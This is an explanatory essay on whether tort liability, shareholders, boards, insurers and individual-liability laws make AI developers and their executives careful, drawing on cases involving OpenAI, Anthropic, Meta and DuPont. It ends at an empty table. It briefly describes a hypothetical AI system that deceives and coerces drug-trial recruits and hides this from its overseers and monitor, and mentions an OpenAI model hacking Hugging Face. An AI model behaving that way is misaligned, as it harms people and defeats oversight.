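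Companies sometimes reserve the right to take back pay from someone who has behaved badly, which is called a clawback. OpenAI's terms could take back pay from someone who had only described bad behavior by others. Altman responded that the company had never enforced the provision and that he had not known about it, as Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Piper then published documents, some signed by Altman, that gave the company broad power over former employees' equity.

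Later that month OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the promise not to criticize the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

A threat can silence people even if the company never carries it out, and this one was much larger than anything liability would cost an engineer. At OpenAI's current valuation, someone with $5 million of vested stock would lose about $59,000 if the company paid $10 billion in damages. Under the old terms, the same person could have lost the whole $5 million for speaking publicly about careless testing after leaving.

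Former employees who are free to speak may still own stock that would lose value if people believed their warnings. If a public warning cut OpenAI's value by 2%, someone with $5 million of stock would lose $100,000, more than their share of the $10 billion in damages.

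## Whether investors and boards press for safety

Founders and staff own only part of a large AI developer. Outside investors own most of the rest and bear most of what the company pays in damages, so they have a reason to want careful managers. In an ordinary company, they also elect the directors, who can fire the chief executive. If this oversight works, it may not matter much that an engineer would lose so little on their own shares after an accident, because the engineer's managers answer to people who could lose billions.

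### Losses that shareholders never pay

Shareholders have limited liability, which means they can lose only the value of their shares. If a company owes more than it owns, its victims normally can't collect the difference from its shareholders. Limited liability is a large part of why people will buy shares in companies they know little about. It also makes every company judgment-proof above some level of harm.

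Suppose a developer worth $1.75 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when it listed, is about to release a model that has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The risk and harm figures are hypothetical. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the shareholders can lose at most $1.75 trillion, so their expected loss is at most $1.75 billion. A safety program that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm. It would save the shareholders at most $875 million, so if they think only about this stock, they should want managers to skip the program.

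In a 1986 paper, Shavell showed that the judgment-proof problem is milder under a negligence rule. If courts treat the $1 billion program as due care, a developer that runs it avoids the whole $1.75 billion of expected liability. Shareholders therefore want the program, provided a court can tell whether the developer ran it.

The prospect of catastrophe does not seem to deter investors. Before its listing, Anthropic warned them that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It still raised about $117 billion after costs from the listing and a private sale alongside it (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Perhaps the buyers thought the risk was tiny, or considered that limited liability capped their own losses.

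### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Weil (2024) wants courts to charge developers for catastrophic risk while the developers can still pay. He proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. When a model causes modest harm in a way that could easily have been much worse, the court would add a sum that reflects the catastrophe that could have happened.

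In his example, an AI system must recruit volunteers for a risky drug trial. It deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its overseers and the AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million. A solvent company can pay these damages, and its shareholders would bear the full loss.

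American courts would have trouble doing this under current law. They generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil accepts that plaintiffs could seldom prove either in an AI case. The punitive award in his example is also 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could relax the malice requirement. He also concedes that estimating the chance of a catastrophe is very hard, but points out that a regulator would have to make the same estimate before seeing how the system fails.

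The proposal also depends on near misses happening. If only one in ten such deployments produced a near miss that reached a court, the developer in the example would expect to pay $200 million for a risk that costs other people $2 billion. Courts could multiply the award by ten, but many developers could not pay $20 billion. Weil acknowledges that his approach works badly if warning incidents are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to expect that. The July hack of Hugging Face by an OpenAI model gives him some support, since it is plausibly a limited accident that reveals a larger danger.

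He also mentions that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents might do little to prevent large ones, which seems at least as serious a problem. A developer could train out the clumsy misbehavior that leads to lawsuits but leave in place misbehavior that is rarer and more dangerous.

### When parent companies stopped paying for cleanups

There is good evidence from industrial pollution that owners press for less care when they stop being liable. Many industrial plants belong to subsidiaries of larger companies, and a parent company has limited liability for its subsidiary, just as an individual shareholder does.

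Under the US Superfund law, the Environmental Protection Agency can make whoever owns or operates a toxic site pay to clean it up. The average cleanup costs $43 million, and some cost far more than a subsidiary can pay. Until 1998, appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay instead. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have, while others held it liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. The Supreme Court then ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent is liable only if it has abused the corporate form or has run the polluting facility itself. This gave parents new protection in regions where courts had applied the broader rules and changed little elsewhere.

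Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the ruling as a natural experiment. They used data on 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003 to compare plants in the two groups of regions before and after the ruling. Their main estimates compare plants with the same parent and adjust for trends in each chemical. Plants whose parents gained protection increased the toxic waste they put into the ground by about 5% to 9% relative to the others. Where the parent was publicly traded, the increase was about 17%.

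Akey and Appel found no clear change in the plants' output or employment, but the plants made fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution. Plants without a parent company, which had no reason to respond to the ruling, did not pollute more. This makes it less likely that something else in those regions caused the increase in pollution.

Shares of parent companies with many affected plants also rose roughly 1% more than those of other parents in the days after the court heard arguments. Share prices didn't react to the decision itself. Akey and Appel think investors had guessed the outcome by then, which is plausible because the decision was unanimous. Still, a reaction on only one of the two dates is fairly weak evidence.

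The extra pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills, as the judgment-proof argument predicts. It was also concentrated in companies whose executives' pay rose most when the share price became more volatile, which fits the earlier finding about stock options and product recalls. Akey and Appel advise caution about these comparisons because the groups differed in other ways.

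The study partly supports the idea that owners discipline managers, at least for harm that the owners expect to pay for. An AI company that moved its riskiest products into a thinly funded subsidiary would have a similar incentive.

### Whether pollution paid for DuPont's shareholders

Owners may also prefer that a company cause harm even when it could easily afford to pay for the damage. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales 2026, first circulated in 2017) examines a decision by the chemical company DuPont. For decades, DuPont used a toxic chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 1984 it knew that PFOA accumulated in human blood and had reached the local drinking water.

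Executives met that May to consider whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but install an incinerator to reduce emissions, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favored stopping, but the executives carried on as before, and the company more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales used internal documents from later lawsuits to estimate what each option was worth in 1984. They gave later payments less weight because a company can earn a return on the money until it has to pay.

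| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from making Teflon with PFOA | About $1.1 billion |
| Harm to the health of people nearby | At least $369 million |
| Legal payments DuPont eventually made | About $100 million |
| Cost of the incinerator | $18.8 million |

The incinerator was well worth its $18.8 million price to society, but it was worth buying for shareholders only if it saved them at least that much in expected legal payments. With $100 million at stake, the chance of being caught had to be about 19% or more.

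DuPont paid more than $1.1 billion, most of it decades after 1984. The largest payment, a $670 million settlement in 2017, was worth about $31 million in 1984 at the 9.8% interest rate that Shapira and Zingales use. The result depends heavily on this rate. If interest had been 5% and inflation 2%, the same legal payments would have been worth about $300 million in 1984, and a roughly 10% chance of being caught would have justified the incinerator.

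Shapira and Zingales think the chance looked lower than 19% at the time, because the plaintiffs needed a lot of luck. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the case through a family connection. DuPont's own lawyers had written candid emails without realizing that a court could obtain them. West Virginia had just begun letting people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The plaintiffs' lawyers then spent settlement money on a huge health study, which linked PFOA to six diseases. If each of these four events had a 50% chance and all were necessary, the chance of success was about 6%.

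That argument is suggestive but not decisive. Almost any successful lawsuit looks unlikely if one lists every event that led to it, and different plaintiffs might have won with different evidence. Nobody knows what probability the executives had in mind. The calculation also omits damage to DuPont's reputation, and including it would make the incinerator more attractive. Still, the decision was strikingly close for shareholders, given how little the incinerator cost compared with the harm.

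Better alignment between managers and shareholders would probably not have helped. Most DuPont directors were already in a bonus plan tied to the company's earnings, and its executives held about 1.5 million stock options. When Shapira and Zingales searched news coverage of the scandal, they found no mention of the business executives who had made the decision. Of the 29 people on the board in 1984, 19 had died or retired by 2003, when the press took a serious interest.

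AI accidents may reach court much sooner. State attorneys general sued OpenAI about three months after the Hugging Face hack, and discounting makes almost no difference over three months. DuPont's reasoning would apply better to any AI harms that are slower or harder to trace, such as a gradual effect on users' mental health.

### Investors who own several rivals

Many shareholders own stock in more than one AI developer. An index fund, for example, may hold shares in Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic. Developers also invest in each other. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock around the time of the listing. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

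Suppose a fund owns 5% of each of three rival AI companies, and one of them has to pay $10 billion in damages. The fund loses $500 million. If customers move to the other two and add $6 billion to their combined value, the fund gets $300 million back and has less reason to press the first company to be careful. But if the accident costs the other two $8 billion each, by scaring customers away from AI or leading to new rules, the fund loses another $800 million. It then has more reason to want the first company to be careful than someone who owns only that company's shares.

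A very broad fund owns shares in the AI developer and also in the companies its AI might harm. If an AI agent shuts down banks and airlines, the fund loses money on those shares whether or not a court makes the developer pay. Damages would mostly move money between companies it owns shares in. The fund should therefore care about the total harm, including any harm too large for the developer to pay for, which limited liability lets an ordinary shareholder ignore.

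It is less clear that such funds would act on this. They follow thousands of companies and know little about how any of them tests its models. They also share in the gains that a fast launch brings across the economy, so they may want speed as well as care.

### What directors must watch

Shareholders who want a company to take more care usually have to work through its board. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, so their directors have a legal duty to oversee them. If directors fail in that duty, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf, which is called a derivative suit.

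The duty takes its name from *In re Caremark*, a 1996 case about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win. Shareholders have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, so directors who tried to oversee the company but did it badly are not liable. Shareholders can show bad faith by proving that the directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or consciously ignored warnings from the one they had.

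Delaware's Supreme Court gave the duty more force in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people had died after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. The company made only ice cream, so the court treated food safety as "mission critical". The board had no food-safety committee and no regular process for managers to report to it on the subject. Blue Bell had followed some food-safety rules and inspectors had visited its plants, but the court held that this was not board oversight and let the suit go ahead.

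By that reasoning, model safety is probably mission critical for an AI developer, and a board that never discussed it would be taking a legal risk. But the duty does not set a minimum number of weeks of testing, and a board can meet it by forming a safety committee, asking for regular reports and responding to obvious warnings.

A case about the software company SolarWinds suggests that directors may need to do little to meet their duty of oversight. Hackers had slipped malicious code into the company's software and reached thousands of customers. Shareholders sued, complaining that the board had heard nothing about cybersecurity for about two years. A Delaware judge dismissed the suit in 2022, partly because the board had assigned cybersecurity oversight to committees and partly because the company's weak security broke no law. Directors are much more likely to be held liable for ignoring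 illegal conduct than for misjudging a business risk. The oversight duty may therefore matter more for AI once legislators set specific safety requirements.

The duty could still be useful if it gets bad news to directors, because directors who have read a warning find it harder to say later that they did not know. Shapira and Zingales found no sign that DuPont's board took part in the 1984 decision, and they want courts to adjust the duty so that information reaches the top of the company.

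### Who could stop a launch at Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explains that this legal status protects directors from investors' lawsuits if they delay a profitable launch for safety reasons. The public has much less protection if directors decide not to delay, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and at a listed company those suing must together own about $2 million of stock.

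Anthropic's ordinary shareholders cannot replace its board. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes special shares that carry votes but no right to profits. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose most of its directors. Another belongs to the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public investors could not outvote the founders unless the founders disagreed among themselves. In that case, the founders' votes would generally follow those of the public shares, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

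Popular AI notes that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. If the chief executive wanted to launch a model that the trustees thought unsafe, the trustees could not forbid it. They would have to persuade the directors to step in, or replace the directors, which could take longer than the launch.

The trust's hold on its board majority is also limited. It chooses four of the seven directors, but 凤凰网 reports that the board's nominating committee can reject its choice for one of those seats and put the matter to an employee vote. That leaves three seats the trust can fill without anyone else's consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees would presumably vote with their stock in mind, among other things.

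In October 2026, one of the trust's four seats on Anthropic's board was vacant. The trust had chosen three of the six serving directors, and the rules then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). If the board had split evenly over a launch that month, Amodei would have decided whether it went ahead.

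In practice, Amodei and his staff decide when to launch, and a majority of the board could overrule them. A public shareholder who thinks Anthropic is careless can sell, complain or try to sue.

### Who could stop a launch at OpenAI

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation's safety and security committee can order the company to hold back a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow its release. On paper, the committee has more direct power over a launch than Anthropic's trustees do.

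The people who can block a launch at OpenAI have ties to the company. When the new structure began, all of the foundation's directors except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. The foundation also owned about 26% of the company, so blocking a valuable launch would reduce the money it has for charity. Anthropic's trustees do not own a stake in Anthropic.

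A board can have full legal power and still be forced to reverse its decision, as OpenAI's was in November 2023. The directors of the nonprofit that then controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They were not trying to stop a particular launch. Investors pushed for his return, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of the employees had been about to sell shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal had put the sale in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

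## When executives are sued in person, and who pays

Even if shareholders and boards fail to stop a careless launch, a court can order the executive behind it to pay. Victims, states and shareholders can all sue an executive by name, and some have begun to do so over AI. But someone else nearly always ends up paying, so the earlier worked example's assumption that deciders pay nothing personally after an accident is usually close to the truth.

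### Taking part in the wrong

Limited liability protects people as shareholders, but not from liability for harm they personally cause. A delivery driver who carelessly hits a pedestrian is liable along with the employer, and so is a chief executive whose own careless decision injures someone. Unless a statute places a duty on a particular person, the plaintiff has to show that the executive personally participated in the wrong by committing, ordering or approving it.

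The California Supreme Court applied this idea in *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). A woman put up lights outside her condominium after a burglary. The complex's board knew about the burglary but ordered her to disconnect the lights, and an intruder attacked her that night. The court let her sue the board members personally for negligence because she alleged that they had known of the danger and made the decision themselves.

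By the same reasoning, an executive who releases a model after reading that it gives dangerous advice to suicidal teenagers risks personal liability. An executive who never sees the finding faces less risk, but still some, because the California test also covers people who should have known. Personal liability may therefore encourage some executives to avoid involvement in safety decisions, much as a company may prefer not to investigate its own staff.

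Consumer protection laws, which are central to the state suits against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, work similarly. Courts generally ask whether the person took part in the deception or had the power to control it, and whether they knew or should have known about it.

### Exculpation and indemnification

An executive who loses such a case may still pay nothing. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, gives companies several ways to protect their leaders.

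An exculpation clause is a term in a company's charter that frees directors from paying damages to the company or its shareholders for mere carelessness. Delaware has allowed these clauses since 1986. The year before, its Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union liable for approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting. The case settled for $23.5 million. The directors had only $10 million of insurance, but the family that bought the company paid most of the difference.

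Exculpation does not cover disloyalty, bad faith or knowingly breaking the law. Since 2022 companies have been able to extend it to senior officers, but not in derivative suits. It also does not block claims by outsiders, so someone injured by a chatbot can sue the chief executive whatever the charter says.

When outsiders sue them, executives rely on indemnification, the company's promise to pay their legal costs and liabilities. Delaware lets a company pay an executive's judgments, settlements and fines if the executive acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct served the company, or at least did not harm it. A chief executive who cut testing short to launch before a rival might well meet that standard, because the early launch was meant to help the company.

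In a derivative suit, any damages go to the company, so a company that paid them for its directors would be paying itself. Delaware therefore lets the company cover directors' legal costs but not the settlement or judgment.

### The three parts of directors' and officers' insurance

Companies buy directors' and officers' insurance partly to fill that gap. A policy usually has three parts:

- Side A pays directors and officers directly when the company cannot indemnify them, because it is insolvent or because the law forbids it.
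- Side B repays the company for money it has spent on indemnifying them.
- Side C covers the company itself. At a listed company, this part usually applies only to claims about its securities, such as a suit by investors who say it misled them.

Policies exclude deliberate fraud, crime and illegal personal profit, but an insurer can usually refuse to pay on these grounds only after a final court judgment establishes the misconduct. Most cases settle, so an executive accused of fraud often stays covered. Delaware's Supreme Court held in 2021 that the state's public policy does not forbid insuring fraud, while a California statute bars insurers from paying for willful harm. Many policies also exclude fines and penalties.

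Directors' and officers' policies also commonly exclude bodily injury, and this exclusion matters more for AI. If parents sue a chief executive over a child's suicide, the insurer will probably refuse to pay under that policy. The company's general liability policy may pay instead, because such policies cover injuries to the public and usually cover executives for what they do in their jobs.

| Who sues the executive | Exculpation clause | Indemnification by the company | Directors' and officers' insurance |
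|---|---|---|---|
| An injured person | No protection | Allowed if the executive acted in good faith | Usually excludes bodily injury |
| A state, under consumer law | No protection | Allowed if the executive acted in good faith | May pay legal costs, but often excludes penalties |
| Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Protects directors who were only careless | Legal costs only | Side A can pay the settlement |

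An executive is most likely to pay when several of these protections fail at once. Suppose that skipping a safety test adds one percentage point to the chance of a $200 million judgment against a chief executive who is rich enough to pay it. With no protection, skipping the test adds $2 million to the executive's expected personal costs. If the chance that the company and its insurers fail to pay is only one in twenty, it adds $100,000. These figures are invented, but some evidence exists on how often the protections fail.

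### How often directors have paid

In *Outside Director Liability*, Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) looked for cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies had paid from their own pockets. Outside directors sit on a company's board but do not work for it. The search found 13 cases, in a period with thousands of shareholder suits.

The largest payments followed the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, both of which went bankrupt. Ten Enron directors paid $13 million between them, and twelve WorldCom directors paid about $25 million. The investors leading the WorldCom suit had insisted that the directors pay some of the settlement themselves, to set an example.

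Black, Cheffins and Klausner argue that outside directors face a real risk of paying personally only when the company is insolvent, its insurance is too small, the evidence against the directors is strong, and they are rich enough to be worth pursuing. Otherwise, plaintiffs do better to settle for insurance money, which is quicker and easier to get. Directors who are sued mostly lose time, peace of mind and perhaps reputation.

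The study is less informative about chief executives, who make more decisions than outside directors and so are more likely to have taken part in wrongdoing. They are also generally richer. But most have the same insurance and stronger reasons to expect the company's help. Their risk of paying is therefore probably higher than an outside director's, but still not high.

A catastrophic AI accident might bankrupt the developer and use up its insurance, leaving founders worth billions as attractive targets for lawsuits. This is one of the few situations in which personal liability would add much to the founders' losses on their shares, because they might have sold some shares before the accident and kept the money.

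### Insurers that do not watch

If insurers watched boards closely and charged careless companies more, directors' and officers' insurance might protect executives from paying while still making them careful.

For *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007), Baker and Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers, claims managers and others in the insurance industry. They report that insurers do almost nothing to monitor a company's governance after selling it a policy, and do little to control its legal spending after a claim.

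Insurers try to assess a company before they set its premium. In a companion paper, Baker and Griffith describe underwriters who read a company's accounts and also meet its senior managers to try to judge their character and the company's culture. A company with worse governance may therefore pay more. But the company pays the premium, which is small for a large company, so it puts little pressure on any one executive.

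Baker and Griffith thought the most convincing explanation for insurers' lack of monitoring was that managers choose the insurance. Managers want protection from lawsuits but do not want an insurer telling them how to run the company, so an insurer that insisted on inspections would risk losing customers to one that did not.

The interviews took place about twenty years ago and were mostly about shareholder suits, so they are not conclusive evidence of how insurers would treat AI safety. But they are a reason to doubt that an insurer will intervene just because it has money at stake. For insurers to make AI companies safer, as Trout hopes, they would have to behave quite differently from the ones Baker and Griffith interviewed.

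### Whose money settled the Facebook case

In 2019 Facebook (now Meta) agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a $5 billion penalty over its handling of users' privacy. The case followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained the data of tens of millions of users. Facebook paid the penalty from its own funds, so its shareholders bore the cost. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, owned roughly 13% of the company, so his share was about $650 million.

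Some shareholders had already brought a derivative suit in 2018. The defendants included Zuckerberg, the former operating chief Sheryl Sandberg, and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, according to *$190M Settlement Secured in Case Against Meta*, an announcement by Scott+Scott, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. The shareholders said the directors had failed to stop repeated privacy violations, and that this had cost the company billions in fines and legal fees.

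They also alleged that the FTC had planned to name Zuckerberg as a defendant, and that the board agreed to a much larger penalty than necessary in the FTC settlement so that he would escape personal liability. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that they sought at least $7 billion. No court decided whether these allegations were true, but if they were, the threat of personal liability did have a large effect: it made other shareholders pay billions to remove it.

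The trial opened on 16 July 2025 and was the first to test the *Caremark* duty of oversight, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). The parties settled on its second day, before Zuckerberg had to testify. They kept the amount, $190 million, secret until November, and the court approved the settlement in April 2026.

KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case* reports that the money came from directors' and officers' insurance, although a Reuters report by Hals described Zuckerberg and the other defendants as having agreed to pay the company. Exculpation could not defeat a claim that the directors had acted in bad faith, and Delaware law did not let Meta indemnify them for a derivative settlement. That left insurance, for which a company normally pays the premiums.

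The plaintiffs' lawyers planned to ask for up to 30% of the settlement and $4.8 million in expenses. If they got the full amount, Meta would be left with about $128 million, less than 3% of the FTC penalty. Zuckerberg's share of that would be about $17 million, so on paper he gained from settling a claim against him.

The settlement also changed Meta's policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblowers, which may have some value. And seven years of litigation must have taken up the defendants' time and worried them. Even so, Zuckerberg lost far more through his shares when the company paid the penalty than through the lawsuit against him.

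### Florida's case against Altman

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims. Nine of them name Altman, including those for negligence, gross negligence, defective design and breaches of the state's consumer protection law. The other, for fraud, is against OpenAI alone.

Florida bases its claim against Altman on his personal participation. It alleges that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production and approved the conduct that harmed users. Its most specific example is the launch of the GPT-4o model in 2024. Florida says OpenAI moved the launch to the day before a competing Google release and cut months of safety testing to one week. It also says Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time.

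If Florida can prove that Altman refused a request for more testing, its case against him will be much stronger than one based on his job title, because he will have made the safety decision himself. The state quotes an employee who says OpenAI planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. That is evidence of haste, but it does not show what Altman did.

Florida is seeking damages and a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation of its consumer law. A violation is willful if the defendant knew or should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a court found 100,000 willful violations, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion, though it is hard to predict how a court would count them.

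Because "willful" has this broad meaning, Florida could win the penalty without proving that Altman deliberately deceived anyone. OpenAI might then still be able to indemnify him on the ground that he acted in good faith. A finding of gross negligence would make indemnification harder, since Florida alleges a conscious disregard for people's lives.

The state could also refuse to settle unless Altman pays part of the settlement himself. The US Securities and Exchange Commission routinely does something similar by requiring people who settle with it to promise not to seek insurance or reimbursement for their penalties.

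So far, the judges have dealt with where to hear the case. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that the case moved to federal court in the summer and that a federal judge returned it to state court in September. That decision did not settle whether Altman is personally liable.

On 28 September Florida asked the state court to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without outside guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Such an order could affect Altman more than damages would, because OpenAI can pay damages for him, but if he disobeyed an order that named him, the judge could hold him in contempt and fine or jail him.

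### Texas and the private suits

Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October 2026 under its deceptive trade practices law. It alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe while its safeguards were failing. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) calls the attempt to hold Altman personally liable unusual. Texas seeks up to $10,000 per violation and a court-appointed expert to approve new models. OpenAI replied that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT's safeguards, and that safety policies should apply to the whole industry.

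The Texas suit adds less to the evidence than a separate investigation might, because some of its passages match Florida's complaint almost word for word. Politics may also have influenced the choice of defendant. Attorney General Ken Paxton was in a close race for the US Senate, and Altman's competitor Elon Musk was helping to fund Paxton's campaign (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). By early December the case was six weeks old, too early to expect a ruling on Altman's liability.

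Private plaintiffs have also sued Altman. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that Altman rushed out GPT-4o over the objections of safety staff. They also sued unnamed employees who allegedly helped decide to skip safety tests, and unnamed investors who allegedly pressed for the launch. It is rare for a suit like this to target decision-makers below the chief executive, and few engineers could pay enough to make suing them worthwhile.

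Later suits use a wider range of claims. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) accuses Altman and several OpenAI companies of negligence, unfair competition and selling a defective product. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) also alleges negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it. Negligence seems the most natural basis for a claim against Altman personally, because strict product liability applies to whoever makes or sells a product, and he can argue that OpenAI made and sold this one.

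Many of the California cases are now before a single court in San Francisco, according to *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs. Grouping the cases should make it cheaper to investigate who made which decisions about GPT-4o, but it does not settle whether Altman is liable.

In a related federal case, the family of a man who killed his mother and himself is suing OpenAI and Altman. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a judge refused to end the suit in April 2026. The defendants had argued that it overlapped too much with a suit in state court, so the ruling did not address whether Altman was personally at fault.

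### The founders of Character.AI

The first prominent case of this kind concerned Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where the two had developed chatbots before leaving to start Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after becoming deeply attached to one of the company's chatbots. Garcia alleged that the founders had designed and released the product knowing it could harm children.

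The founders objected that a Florida court had no power over them because they lived and worked elsewhere. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead and allowed Garcia to gather evidence on that objection before the court ruled on it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court ruled on whether the founders were personally at fault.

The terms are confidential, and it is not clear whether the founders paid anything. Shazeer could probably have afforded to, since he reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024 when Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired him back.

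### Policies that exclude AI

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted what it called an absolute AI exclusion for several products, including directors' and officers' insurance. It removes cover for claims arising from the use, development or deployment of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American industry, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026.

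Both exclusions are optional for insurers, and their existence does not show how many policies contain them. An AI developer would have a strong reason to refuse Berkley's version, since almost any claim against its leaders would relate to AI. A bank that uses a chatbot might accept it more readily.

If such exclusions became standard, executives would be more exposed in derivative suits, where the company cannot pay the settlement, and after a bankruptcy, when it has no money to pay. If Meta's policies had excluded privacy claims, Zuckerberg and his fellow directors would have had to pay the $190 million themselves or go to trial. A solvent developer could still indemnify its chief executive against claims by injured users and most claims by states.

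A large developer might get around this by insuring its directors and officers through a captive insurer, an insurance company that it owns. Delaware has allowed such insurance since 2022. A captive can cover derivative settlements, but not fraud established by a final court judgment. The company and its shareholders would then end up paying.

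## Laws and pay rules aimed at individuals

When a court orders an executive to pay damages, the company or its insurers usually pay. Legislators can write penalties that are harder to pass on, such as a prison sentence or a fine that the employer may not reimburse. They tried such penalties on bankers and factory owners well before anyone proposed them for AI.

### Britain's named managers

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to punish senior bankers because many decisions had gone through committees. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, requires each bank to set out in advance what each senior manager is responsible for. The bank records this in a statement of responsibilities, and regulators must approve the manager before they start. Each year the bank must also certify that more junior staff who could do serious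 harm are fit for their jobs.

If a bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area, but they have to prove the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament first planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before it took effect. A separate offense carries up to seven years in prison for a senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail, though prosecutors do not appear to have used it.

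In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was improving individual behavior. This is weak evidence because firms have a reason to praise a regime to the regulator that enforces it. The regime also covered all banks at once, so there was no similar group of banks outside it for comparison. A 2019 review by the Financial Conduct Authority, the other main regulator, found that senior managers understood what they were accountable for, but many banks could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. The regime therefore seems to have had a clearer effect on senior managers than on ordinary staff.

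The best-known fine for a technical failure followed the bank TSB's move of its 5.2 million customers' accounts to a new computer system in April 2018. The data arrived safely, but the system began failing immediately, and TSB did not return to normal until December. It paid £32.7 million in compensation, and regulators fined it £48.65 million.

In 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. A sister company called Sabis had built the system and was to run it. Abarca was responsible for overseeing that arrangement, and the PRA concluded he had not done enough to check Sabis's assurances that it was ready. Under such a regime, an AI executive who approved a launch because a contractor said the tests had gone well could likewise be fined.

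Abarca's fine was about 0.2% of the bank's and came five years after the migration. It would have been £116,600 without a discount for settling. But the PRA did not have to show that he meant any harm or knew the system would fail.

### Prison for Korean chief executives

South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act sets much harsher penalties. If a worker dies because management neglected its safety duties, the chief executive faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (roughly $700,000). The company can be fined up to 5 billion won. The safety duties include setting up a safety system and giving it enough staff and money, which are decisions a chief executive makes.

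The Act took effect in January 2022 for workplaces with at least 50 workers. Most smaller workplaces had two more years to prepare. This delay allows a simple test, because both groups faced the same economy but only the larger workplaces faced the new penalties. The labor ministry publishes counts of deaths in accidents that it investigates for possible safety violations.

| Workplaces | Deaths in 2021 | Deaths in 2023 | Change |
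|---|---|---|---|
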